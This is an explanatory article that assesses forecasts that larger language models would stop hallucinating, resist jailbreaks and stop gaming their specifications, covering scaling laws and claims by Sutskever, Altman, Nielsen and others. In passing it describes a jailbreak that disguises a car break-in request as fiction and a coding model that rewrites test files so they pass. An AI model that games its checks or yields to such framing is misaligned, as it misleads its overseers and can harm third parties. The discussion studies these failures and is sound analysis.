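# Predictions that scale would cure hallucination, jailbreaks and specification gaming

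## What would it mean for scale to cure a failure?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers have kept building larger models since 2020. Over the same years, many executives, researchers and commentators predicted that growth would eliminate three well-known faults: models state falsehoods as fact, users find wordings that get past the safeguards, and models sometimes meet the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Others predicted that growth would fix none of these. Both groups often did not say what would grow, how much the faults would shrink or by when, so their predictions need clarifying before anyone can judge them right or wrong.

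### How developers build a model, and what scale changes

Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text through the network. It predicts each next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the prediction is off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the manner of the text it learned from. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

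Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Finally, the company builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software.

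Scale means more parameters, more training data or more training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the idea its mathematical form: a model's average prediction error, its loss, falls as a power law in each of these quantities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the basic relation as

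$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is model size, data or compute, $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that no amount of growth gets below, $A$ is a positive constant, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. In many language-model experiments $\alpha$ is small. Take 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes roughly a million times the compute. Parameters and data also have to grow together. A model with too few parameters for its data cannot represent what the data contain, while a model with too many leaves the extra ones undertrained.

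The formula describes average error over a large body of text, not truth, refusals or obedience to instructions. A falling loss means the model matches its training text more closely, including its mistakes, and getting one obscure person's birthday wrong adds almost nothing to the average. So anyone who expects scale to cure a particular failure needs a further argument connecting that failure to the loss.

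A newer model is also not necessarily larger. Between January 2025 and the publication of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, rather than from size alone. Developers also use distillation, which trains a "student" model, usually the smaller of the two, on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Extra reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it uses more training compute, as scaling does, but also changes which behaviour earns reward. When scoring predictions, it makes more sense to count it as a change of method.

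### The three failures

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each time, the model could have abstained, meaning that it could have declined to answer or said that it did not know.

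A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to get into his neighbour's locked car, and it declines. He then says he is writing a crime novel, and the chatbot writes a scene that includes a working method. This failure is harder to measure than false birthdays. *Position* (2025), a paper on research into attacks against language models, points out that "harmful" output has no formal definition. Researchers who attack image classifiers can define success exactly, as a change to the picture that is small by some fixed measure and produces a wrong label, but there is no equivalent for text. A developer could also block every published attack and still be vulnerable to a new one. A forecast that models will become "hard to jailbreak" may therefore mean that most known attacks will stop working, that a skilled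 attacker will need days instead of minutes, or that no attack will work at all.

Specification gaming satisfies the letter of a task, or its scoring rule, while defeating its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework and learns nothing. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues locate the fault in the task description, since the learning algorithm had found a good way to earn the reward. This is a reason to expect trouble from better algorithms, which may find intricate loopholes that poorer ones would miss.

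Specification gaming is usually called reward hacking when it targets the reward signal or test used to train or grade the model. For example, a coding model might rewrite the test file so that every test passes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking during reinforcement learning from specification gaming by deployed models. The distinction also matters for forecasts, because a developer may fix hacked rewards in training and still release a model that cuts corners on tasks nobody anticipated.

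### Cannot, or does not

Whether scale should help at all depends on why the model fails. In a capability failure, the model cannot do what its user wants, even with a good prompt and a reward for success. In an alignment failure, the model can do what its user wants, but its training leads it to do something else.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, defines the distinction fairly precisely. A model counts as capable of a task if a better prompt, further training on far less data than pre-training used, or a direct change to the network gets it to do the task. It also counts as capable if it can do another task that requires the same ability. A model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of A and can distinguish situations that call for A from those that call for B.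 The paper presents these conditions as sufficient but not definitive. Its informal version describes the model as "choosing" not to do the task, with quotation marks because it is unclear how far such a program has intentions, and the term "alignment failure" does not imply that it has any.

The same paper describes a complication called robustness failure. An input unlike anything in the training data can make a model temporarily unable to do something it otherwise does well. By the definitions above, this is a capability failure, although from outside the model appears to have the ability and not use it. Some jailbreaks, such as those that use strings of gibberish, may work this way.

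None of the three failures comes entirely from weakness in the model or entirely from what training encourages. Hallucination is the clearest example. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced a test built around human misconceptions, separates falsehoods that the training objective encourages, because people write them often, from falsehoods caused by some weakness in the model. More training on the same text should reduce the second kind, but it may also make the model repeat popular myths more fluently. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sorts responses by whether the model can solve the question, meaning it answers correctly in more than half of repeated tries, and by whether it answers or abstains. Only answering a question it cannot solve counts as overconfidence. Such responses become less common if the model learns more facts or learns to abstain when it doesn't know. Scaling gives a direct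 reason to expect more facts, but much less reason to expect more abstention unless training rewards it.

In a jailbreak, the chatbot in the car example may fail to recognise a burglary lesson inside a story, in which case a more capable model might catch it. Or it may recognise the lesson and write it anyway because its training rewarded going along with the user. Specification gaming, which looks like the purest alignment failure, can also start with a capability failure, as when a coding model rigs the tests because it cannot write the program. If the model could have reported honestly that it was stuck, hiding this is an alignment failure.

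### Three claims under one slogan

"Scale will fix it" can mean different things. The same-recipe claim is that the failure will go away if developers add parameters, with data and compute to match, and leave the training method and the product unchanged. The looser next-generation claim is that the failure will fade as models become more capable, by whatever mixture of size and method, because it was a symptom of limited ability. The eventual-fix claim is hardly about scale, since it holds only that somebody will find a remedy in time, which could be a filter, a search tool or a new grading scheme.

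A company whose model hallucinates should buy more chips if the same-recipe claim is right, but if only the eventual-fix claim is right, someone has to work on hallucination specifically, because making the model larger won't fix it.

An invented example shows how the same results can confirm one of these claims and refute another. A company trains a small model and a large one on the same text by the same method, and sells the large one as Version 1. A forecaster predicts that within two years the company's product will give fewer than five wrong answers per hundred factual questions. The company then redoes the large model's post-training to give some reward for admitting ignorance, adds web search, and sells the result as Version 2. The scores per hundred questions are as follows.

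| Invented model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 10 billion parameters | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Large, 100 billion parameters, same recipe (Version 1) | 35 | 62 | 3 |
| Large, new post-training, no search | 33 | 22 | 45 |
| Large, new post-training, with search (Version 2) | 80 | 4 | 16 |

The forecaster was right, and the eventual-fix claim holds. The same-recipe claim fails on the same table, since wrong answers rose from 60 to 62 with ten times the parameters. The company would advertise that the next-generation claim held, because Version 2 is a better product than Version 1. But the underlying model was no larger, and without search it recalled slightly fewer facts. The new post-training removed 40 of the 58 wrong answers that disappeared, and the search tool removed the other 18.

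Whether scale appears to cure a failure can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of claim. Between the small model and the large one, the number of right answers improved from 20 to 35, while wrong answers barely changed as a share of all questions. But as a share of the questions that the model did not get right, wrong answers rose from 75% to 95%, because the large model had almost stopped abstaining. Benchmarks differ in which of these shares they call the "hallucination rate", so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

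### How to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires knowing which failure it concerns, what kind of scaling or other change is supposed to cure it, the deadline, and the size of the promised improvement. A prediction "held" if that improvement arrived by the deadline and came from the predicted change. If the forecaster didn't name a change, only the outcome counts. A prediction "held in part" if a substantial share of the improvement arrived in time, or if all of it did but came from a different change. It "missed" if the deadline passed with little improvement or the failure got worse.

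Some predictions get the verdict "too vague to score". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, on which error rates fall as a power law of compute, from a strong one, on which new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as errors fall. They argue that evidence could refute the weak version but not the strong one, which doesn't specify which abilities will emerge and when. A promise that bigger models will some day "understand" what people want has the same defect. But a prediction can be testable without a deadline. One well-run comparison can count against "Each larger model will hallucinate less than the last". When a speaker's words fit two of the three claims and those claims get different verdicts, it is fairer to call the prediction too vague than to pick the reading that makes the speaker look wise or foolish.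 The same rule applies to predictions that scale would fix nothing.

### Which evidence counts for most

The best evidence about the effect of scale itself comes from families of models that differ in little but size. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a widely used family, with models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters that all saw the same data in the same order. If the largest model behaves differently from the smallest, the parameter count is the likely cause. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used this family for that reason. It also notes the main drawback, that academics still can't run controlled experiments on frontier models, which have roughly a hundred billion to over a trillion parameters. Applying a Pythia result to those models means extrapolating, perhaps a hundredfold. And because the data stay fixed, the family can show only the effect of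 adding parameters, not what happens when data grow too.

Comparisons between models of similar ability but different training test the effect of the training, but they need care. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that extra training can damage a model's ability to recall a fact or stand up to a misleading user, and the damaged model will then score as more misaligned although its disposition has not changed. To guard against this, the paper flags any retrained model whose capability score falls more than 5 percentage points below the original's, and it compares models that went through comparable training on different content. Presumably, a gain in ability can also be mistaken for a gain in alignment.

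Comparisons between successive product generations are the weakest evidence about the effect of scale, yet most public argument rests on them. A new release may differ from the old one in size, data, post-training, reasoning time, filters and search all at once, and outsiders know little about how developers build most of the advanced models. These comparisons are good evidence for the eventual-fix claim because they measure what people use, but they provide little evidence about which change caused an improvement. They are more informative when testers switch off the search tool and report abstentions separately from wrong answers, and comparisons made this way deserve more weight than launch-day charts.

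## Who predicted that these failures would fade, and why?

Only two of the forecasters below who expected hallucination to fade argued mainly from model size: an essayist writing in 2020 and a usability consultant who fitted straight lines to leaderboard data in 2025. The rest relied on human feedback, commercial pressure, better data or more computation in general, or gave no reason. This difference matters for scoring the forecasts, because a correct prediction that human feedback would cure hallucination would not show whether larger models hallucinate less.

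### The argument from prediction

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Many people had expected the returns from making models larger to diminish by then. Gwern Branwen (2020) argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that they had not, and that "problems with simple neural networks vanish" when developers train very large networks on very large amounts of data. The essay dates from 28 May 2020, but Branwen has added to it since.

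His case rests on what a model must learn to predict text well. Prediction error can be measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. One that has learned how often each letter and space occurs needs about 5. Learning which words exist lowers this to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together (so that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely) lowers it to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense, although the model may still write that Washington was president after Jefferson. Between 1 and 2 bits, short passages sound human. People doing the same task reach about 0.7.

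Branwen attributes the remaining gap to everything the model still gets wrong, such as ice cream that melts in a freezer, or a man who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later. Each of these mistakes adds very little to the model's average error. A model that always used the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle would beat one that picked pronouns at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, and the later mistakes make far less difference than that.

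Branwen takes the same arithmetic as a reason to expect scale to correct rare mistakes, though it can also count against scale as a cure, since one wrong birthday barely moves the average. He argues that once a model has mastered spelling and grammar, only rare mistakes are left to improve on, so any further fall in the error has to come from correcting them. He also thinks accuracy is the efficient way to correct them, because "truth is one and error many". A model that has the order of the presidents right will predict better in biographies, timelines and exam papers, whereas a wrong order helps only with texts that contain the same mistake.

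Branwen also explains why a large network would learn general rules when it could memorise its training text. He pictures it as many smaller networks, some of which memorise while others learn the underlying pattern. The memorisers learn fastest, and they dominate when data is scarce. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But GPT-3's training text contains far more sums than that, so a memoriser would have to be enormous to store them all, and training comes to favour the part of the network that can add. Branwen writes that "neural nets are lazy", meaning that they memorise unless the data is too large and varied.

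This reasoning is strongest where there is a rule to find, as in addition, where the rule is much shorter than any list of sums. No rule yields Adam Kalai's birthday, so a model has to memorise it, and Branwen's argument gives much less reason to expect that a model that hasn't memorised the date will admit it.

Branwen was more careful about specifics than his talk of vanishing problems suggests. He wrote that the argument had never convinced him in earlier years, when it might have turned out that learning the subtle things required more text than exists, or networks too large for anyone to build. GPT-3 changed his mind. To look further ahead, he used a scaling formula fitted to models of the GPT-3 family:

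$$L(C) = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A successor with a thousand times the compute would reach 1.24, about 28% lower. Branwen then asked what abilities such a drop would bring, and answered, "I don't know." In his essay he forecast a number for the loss, but gave no date or rate for false statements.

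### Human feedback as the cure

By early 2023 ChatGPT had made hallucination a widely known problem, and the researchers who built it were explaining how they planned to address it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the strongest believers in scale, discussed it with the journalist Craig Smith shortly before the release of GPT-4, in an interview published by HackerNoon. After Smith complained that ChatGPT had credited him with awards he had never won, Sutskever said he was "not that confident" that such limitations would still be around in two years.

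Sutskever thought human feedback, rather than a bigger model, could stop a model from inventing awards. In his view, pre-training teaches models so much about the world that existing ones "already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality", but a language model is "a little bit less great for producing good outputs". Human feedback is supposed to improve those outputs. People's reactions to the model show when an answer was unwelcome, and reinforcement learning makes such answers less likely. Sutskever saw "quite a high chance that this approach will be able to address hallucinations completely". But when asked whether the model would really learn, he replied, "let's find out", and he allowed that some variant of the feedback loop might be needed.

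In the terms of the previous section, Sutskever treated hallucination as largely an alignment failure. He thought the model had the knowledge but its training did not yet bring it out. If he was right, adding parameters would not help, at least on questions whose answers the model had already learned.

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, gave a more detailed diagnosis in a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder, an AI news site. He divided hallucinations into two kinds. Sometimes a model continues a pattern, for instance by accepting a false premise in the question or building on its own earlier mistake. At other times it guesses wrong. Schulman traced part of the guessing to the examples of good answers that developers use in post-training, which can teach a model to make things up even when they are all accurate. If *Star Wars* appeared many times in the model's pre-training text, an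 example that gives the film's genre as science fiction teaches the model to state something it already has stored. But if the spin-off film about Han Solo never appeared in that text, an example that correctly gives its title as *Solo* teaches the model to produce a title even when it has none stored.

The person writing the examples usually can't tell which facts a given model has stored. Schulman expected the trouble to be worse when developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, since the small model learns to answer in the manner of a system that knows more. (This gives size a role, but an indirect one: what counts is the mismatch between what the model has stored and what its examples demand.)

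Models can apparently estimate, at least on simple questions, whether they know the answer. As a remedy, Schulman suggested adding training examples in which the assistant expresses doubt, challenges a premise or admits an error. Because those examples teach the model how to do these things but not when, he proposed also using reinforcement learning, which can reward doubt where it is appropriate and penalise it where it isn't. He also wanted models to look up sources and cite them.

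Schulman set no deadline, and he named obstacles that Sutskever left out. A long answer usually mixes truth and error, perhaps one mistake in a hundred lines of code, so it is hard to give the whole answer a single grade. OpenAI's reward model at the time learned only which of two answers people preferred, not how much better or more accurate the preferred one was. Raters also often lacked the information to check a claim, so training rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". Smith, for example, could object at once to the awards invented for him, but a rater who had never heard of him would see a fluent and plausible biography.

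### The deadlines of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in June 2023 that OpenAI would get hallucination to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years". By then, he added, "we won't still talk about these". *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he was speaking at a university in New Delhi, in reply to Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who had spent years getting AI systems to invent South Asian recipes. Bagler had said that a hallucinated recipe is a serious problem.

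Counting from June 2023, the period Altman gave ends between December 2024 and June 2025. The size of the promised improvement is less clear. "A much, much better place" could describe a moderate fall in the error rate, while a problem that people no longer talk about would have to be nearly gone. To explain what would bring the improvement, Altman said only that there is a balance between creativity and accuracy and that the model would need to learn which one the user wanted. That sounds more like a change in training than in model size, but he did not exclude either. He also told the same audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth did.

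In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection, posted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025" (quoted in Crovitz, *AI gets accurate*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about the technology, replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, said he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and had heard nothing back. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who had founded a search company, asked Suleyman for an explanation and supporting papers.

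Marcus later said that, in what he called the fine print, Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still gets things wrong 20% of the time. Marcus thought that standard far too lenient for news, biography or medical information. Crovitz does not report that Suleyman accepted the offer, so it seems he never did.

Even with the 20% figure, the two men would have had to agree on which questions to ask, since a model can be wrong 1% of the time about capital cities and 60% of the time about minor scientists. They would also have had to decide whether "I don't know" counted as a success, a failure or neither, whether the model could use a search engine, and whether "by 2025" meant before the year began or before it ended. Bets are useful partly because they force people to settle such details, and within days this one produced a threshold that the original post had lacked.

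Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus assigned probabilities to a more exact version of the prediction. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) opened on 12 June 2023, with GPT-4 at its release as the baseline and a deadline of 30 June 2025. The question covered any OpenAI product, whether or not the improvement came from scale. The community forecast was 80% when 47 people had taken part. By the end there were 65 forecasters and it had fallen to 10%, and Metaculus resolved the question as No.

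The Metaculus community was optimistic for a long time before its forecast fell late on. Its baseline score was −85.7, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% would have earned zero. But the No resolution doesn't rule out a large improvement, because the bar for a Yes was high. If GPT-4 had been wrong on 25 questions in a hundred, a successor that was wrong on six would have improved fourfold, and the question would still have resolved No.

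Others made vaguer optimistic predictions. In July 2023 Bill Gates wrote, in a blog post that O'Brien quotes, that "over time" AI models "can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction", and cited a 2022 OpenAI paper as promising. Shane Orlick, president of the AI writing company Jasper, expected companies such as Google to work hard on the problem because they had to, and thought the models would probably keep improving but might not become perfect.

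Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* and co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, made the commercial argument more fully. He predicted that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024. He reasoned that AI companies earn money by licensing their tools to businesses and governments that insist on accuracy, whereas social media companies profit from misinformation that holds people's attention. His remedy was to give models better information. When NewsGuard's staff tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on a sample of false news stories, the chatbots spread the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. Microsoft's chatbot, which had access to NewsGuard's ratings and its catalogue of false claims, often cited good sources and flagged the false claims it recognised. Crovitz was recommending his own company's product, although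 that does not make the mechanism implausible. His forecast was about data and tools, and it could come true without any change to the model itself.

### Calibration, and the same training stage as culprit

In April 2024 Raza Habib, who ran the London start-up Humanloop and had been a research intern at Google, told a conference that hallucination could be solved. Asked how long this would take, he said "within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*).

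Habib's reason was that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before developers train them on human preferences, and that this training then undoes the calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. He expected preserving this calibration to be much easier than creating it.

A hypothetical example shows why this is grounds for hope. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It is 90% confident in its answers to 50 of them and 20% confident in the rest, and these levels match how often it is right. If it answers every question, it gets 55 right and 45 wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is above 50%, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 50. Wrong answers fall by eight-ninths, although the model has learned nothing new. However, it also no longer gives ten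 correct answers, and developers still have to train the model, or build the product, to abstain when confidence is low.

Habib and Sutskever both focused on training with human feedback but disagreed about its effect. Sutskever expected it to teach a model not to hallucinate. Habib thought that human feedback, as developers then practised it, was destroying the signal that would let a model avoid hallucinating. Schulman's account is compatible with both views. Feedback will encourage confident guesses if raters reward whatever sounds right, but discourage them if raters can reward doubt where it is warranted. None of the three proposed a remedy that required a larger model.

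Habib did not think a complete cure was necessary, or even desirable. He said people already use fault-tolerant products, such as search engines that offer a list of links instead of one answer. He also said that models will have to propose "weird and novel" ideas to produce new knowledge, and that something else can then filter those ideas.

### Straight lines to zero

The clearest forecast based on model size came in February 2025 from Jakob Nielsen, a website and software usability consultant. *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* (Nielsen, 2025) argued that hallucinations were declining because developers had a strong commercial motive to reduce them and because models were getting bigger, which allowed them "to know more and be less likely to hallucinate".

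Nielsen took his data from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The hallucination rate on this leaderboard is the share of a model's summaries that contain something the original document does not support. He found release dates for 72 of the 102 models and fitted a straight line to their hallucination rates over time. The rate fell by 3 percentage points a year, and the line reached zero in February 2027. He then plotted the rate against size for the 62 models whose size he could find or estimate. It fell by 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the line reached zero at about 10 trillion parameters, a size he expected around 2027.

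The second pair of figures is enough to write down the line:

$$H(N) \approx 3\,(13 - \log_{10} N)$$

$H$ is the hallucination rate in per cent and $N$ is the number of parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters should have a rate of about 6%, one with a trillion 3%, and one with 10 trillion zero. At 100 trillion parameters the rate would be minus 3%, which is impossible, so the line has to bend somewhere. Nielsen warned that a regression line is not a true predictor, particularly with data this scattered. He did not believe that hallucinations would reach zero in 2027, because the last cases are always harder than people think, but he expected them to be "an insignificant issue by then in most domains".

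Nielsen took some encouragement from both methods pointing to 2027. But the newer models on the leaderboard were presumably also larger on average, in which case the two charts partly measure the same thing. To convert size into a date, he assumed that a new generation arrives every two years and requires scaling up a hundredfold. He translated this into a drop of 6 points, which follows if the number of parameters grows a hundredfold. If training compute grows a hundredfold instead, and developers divide it evenly between parameters and data, the number of parameters grows only tenfold and the same line gives a drop of 3 points.

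Nielsen's measure also doesn't fully match his explanation. A larger model may well recall more facts, but a model summarising a document is given the facts. His evidence on recall came from a different study, in which 40% of the literature references ChatGPT produced with GPT-3.5 were fictitious, against 29% with GPT-4. That study compares two product generations rather than two sizes of one model.

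Nielsen called his resulting advice "wait and be happy". Because a complex business application can take two years to build, a company could start one even though current models hallucinated too often for it, and expect the problem to have shrunk by launch. For the meantime, he recommended designs that help users check answers, such as a link from each claim to its source.

### From "several years away" to "no longer"

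Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of its money from the chips that train and run these models. At the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, he said that users still had to decide for themselves whether an answer was hallucinated. He thought the industry was several years from answers that people could largely trust, and "in the meantime, we have to keep increasing our computation" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*).

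Huang's idea of computation covered three stages. He compared pre-training to going to college and post-training to going deep into a particular skill. The third stage happens during use, when a model works through a problem step by step. "The longer you think, maybe the higher quality the answer would become," he said of this stage. All three need chips, but only pre-training corresponds closely to scale in the sense of more parameters and data, and the third stage doesn't change the trained model.

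In early February 2026 Huang told CNBC that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating", as quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026) probably covers the same interview, which it dates to Friday 6 February and which was about whether Nvidia's customers were spending too much on data centres. Huang did not explain why hallucination would have stopped. The Decoder allows that he probably meant "significantly less" or "rarely enough that it's barely noticeable". Taken literally, though, his remark is a claim about the present, and a single current model that still hallucinates would disprove it.

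### Which claim each forecaster made

The table sorts these statements by which of the three claims from the previous section they make: that scaling up the same methods will remove the failure, that more capable future models will no longer have it, or that somebody will eventually find a fix.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Stated cause | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen, May 2020 | "problems with simple neural networks vanish" | None | More parameters, data and compute | Same-recipe |
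| Sutskever, early 2023 | "quite a high chance" of addressing hallucinations "completely" | Loosely, two years | Better human feedback | Eventual-fix |
| Schulman, 2023 | Reinforcement learning can reduce guessing | None | Rewards for well-placed doubt; looking up sources | Eventual-fix |
| Altman, June 2023 | "a much, much better place" | December 2024 to June 2025 | Model learns when users want accuracy | Next-generation or eventual-fix |
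| Suleyman, June 2023 | "largely eliminated by 2025" | Start or end of 2025 | None quoted | Next-generation or eventual-fix |
| Gates, July 2023 | Models "can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction" | "over time" | Further research | Eventual-fix |
| Crovitz, for 2024 | Models "begin to stop" making things up | End of 2024 | Commercial pressure; data on reliable sources | Eventual-fix |
| Habib, April 2024 | Solvable "within a year" | April 2025 | Preserving calibration | Eventual-fix |
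| Nielsen, February 2025 | "an insignificant issue" in most domains | 2027 | Larger models; developers' efforts | Same-recipe and next-generation |
| Huang, Hong Kong | Largely trustworthy answers "several years away" | Several years | More computation in training and use | Next-generation |
| Huang, February 2026 | "no longer hallucinating" | Already true | None | Outcome only |

Several of these placements are debatable. Sutskever is listed apart from the next-generation group because that group's claim treats hallucination as a symptom of limited ability, and he thought models already had most of the ability they needed. He could also fit in that group, since he expected models to become far more capable and was speaking just before a major release. Nielsen appears under two claims because he made two arguments. His chart of model sizes supports the same-recipe claim only if the models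 on it differed mainly in size, whereas his chart of release dates reflects every improvement developers made.

Altman and Suleyman gave some of the firmest dates, but their forecasts are the hardest to classify because neither tied his to a particular cause. A listener could have concluded either that GPT-5 or its equivalent would be too capable to hallucinate, or that engineers would have fixed the problem by then. The fair test for both forecasts is therefore whether the improvement arrived, whatever the cause.

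### Extending the argument to jailbreaks

These forecasts are all about hallucination, but some of the reasoning behind them also applies to jailbreaks. Branwen claimed that training on more and harder tasks produces "ever more human-like performance, generalization, and robustness", and jailbreaks often rely on input unlike anything in the training data.

In one of his examples, researchers trained programs on hundreds of levels of a video game, and the programs learned those particular levels but got worse at others. With thousands of levels, they began to cope with levels they had never seen. He also pointed to large image classifiers that had become more robust and whose mistakes had come to resemble human ones.

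By analogy, a chatbot trained on a narrow set of examples might learn to refuse a few hundred phrasings of a request for burglary lessons, but comply when the request is framed as part of a crime novel. With enough variety in its training, it would learn what the phrasings have in common and refuse the crime-novel version too. On this view, jailbreaks are robustness failures, and more data and larger models should make them less common. The argument assumes that the training recipe stays the same, and it gives neither a date nor a target rate.

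The analogy is weaker in one respect, because people write jailbreaks to defeat a particular chatbot and can keep trying until one works, whereas nobody designs a game's unseen levels to defeat the program about to play them. A chatbot that handles 999 disguised requests in a thousand has generalised very well, but a patient attacker may need only the last one. The argument therefore supports a forecast that more of the ordinary attacks will fail, but not, by itself, that a determined attacker will fail.

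Sutskever's remedy for hallucination also applies to jailbreaks, and more directly. He described human feedback as a general way to tell a model "don't do this again" whenever its output is inappropriate, and in the same HackerNoon interview he named more reliable and "more controllable" models among his research interests. Feedback should be easier to give on harmful outputs than on false ones, because a rater may be unable to tell whether Smith won an award but will usually recognise instructions for breaking into a car. But raters can't give feedback on disguised requests they haven't seen, so the developer has to rely on the model to generalise from the ones they have.

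### From understanding to compliance

The optimistic case about specification gaming is that language models have information about what people want that the systems in the classic examples lacked. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block over had a number to increase and no information about what people mean by stacking. A language model has read many descriptions of people stacking things, giving orders, and complaining that somebody followed an order to the letter. When a user asks it to make the tests pass, nearly everything it has learned about programmers indicates that they want a working program rather than a doctored test file.

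Branwen and Sutskever both supply the first half of this argument, because they expected models to understand people better with scale. Branwen argued that to predict text well enough, a model has to follow scenes such as a dinner where a dozen characters are scheming, which takes some grasp of what each of them wants. Sutskever told HackerNoon that a language model learns a compressed representation of the processes behind its training text, including something of people's thoughts, feelings and situations. He also thought that training on images as well as text would help a model understand its task and what people want from it. If specification gaming comes from misreading the task, it should become rarer as models improve.

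The second half of the argument, from understanding what people want to doing it, can take two forms. In the weaker form, understanding makes compliance easier to teach. A developer no longer has to write out everything that "stack the blocks" rules out, because the model already has a usable concept of stacking, and a modest amount of post-training can direct its behaviour towards that concept. In the stronger form, compliance follows more or less automatically, because a system that understands an instruction has no reason to do anything else. The weaker form implies only that scale would make specification gaming easier to fix, while the stronger form implies that scaling up the same recipe would end it.

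Sutskever's account favours the weaker form. He treated learning about the world and producing good outputs as separate tasks, and he assigned the second to human feedback. He also gave an example that fits badly with the stronger form, in which a chatbot became combative after a user told it that Google was a better search engine than Bing. Sutskever remarked that one could say the chatbot was just predicting what people would do, and that people would do this. A model that predicts people better can also better predict their bad temper and their shortcuts, such as a student copying a classmate's homework.

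The two forms also differ about what happens when the reward doesn't match the instruction. Suppose a coding model can tell that its user wants a working program, but in training it earned full marks whenever the tests passed, however it got them to pass. According to the stronger form, the model's understanding should keep it honest anyway. The weaker form doesn't imply this, because the post-training that was meant to direct the model towards the user's intention rewarded passing the tests instead.

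## Have larger models stopped making things up?

Larger models have not stopped inventing facts. They know more, so they have fewer questions to get wrong, but they aren't reliably better than small models at admitting that they don't know an answer. Whether a study finds that scale helps depends largely on which it measures, knowledge or the admission of ignorance.

### Early results

*TruthfulQA*, a 2021 test, gave early evidence that scale could make models less truthful. It has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while people were truthful on 94%. The largest models were generally the least truthful. For example, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

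The larger models did better, though, on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, because they had learned more facts as well as more myths. The test also favored small models somewhat. Many questions that GPT-3 got right were removed from it, and answers that made no claim counted as truthful, which helped models that gave vague replies.

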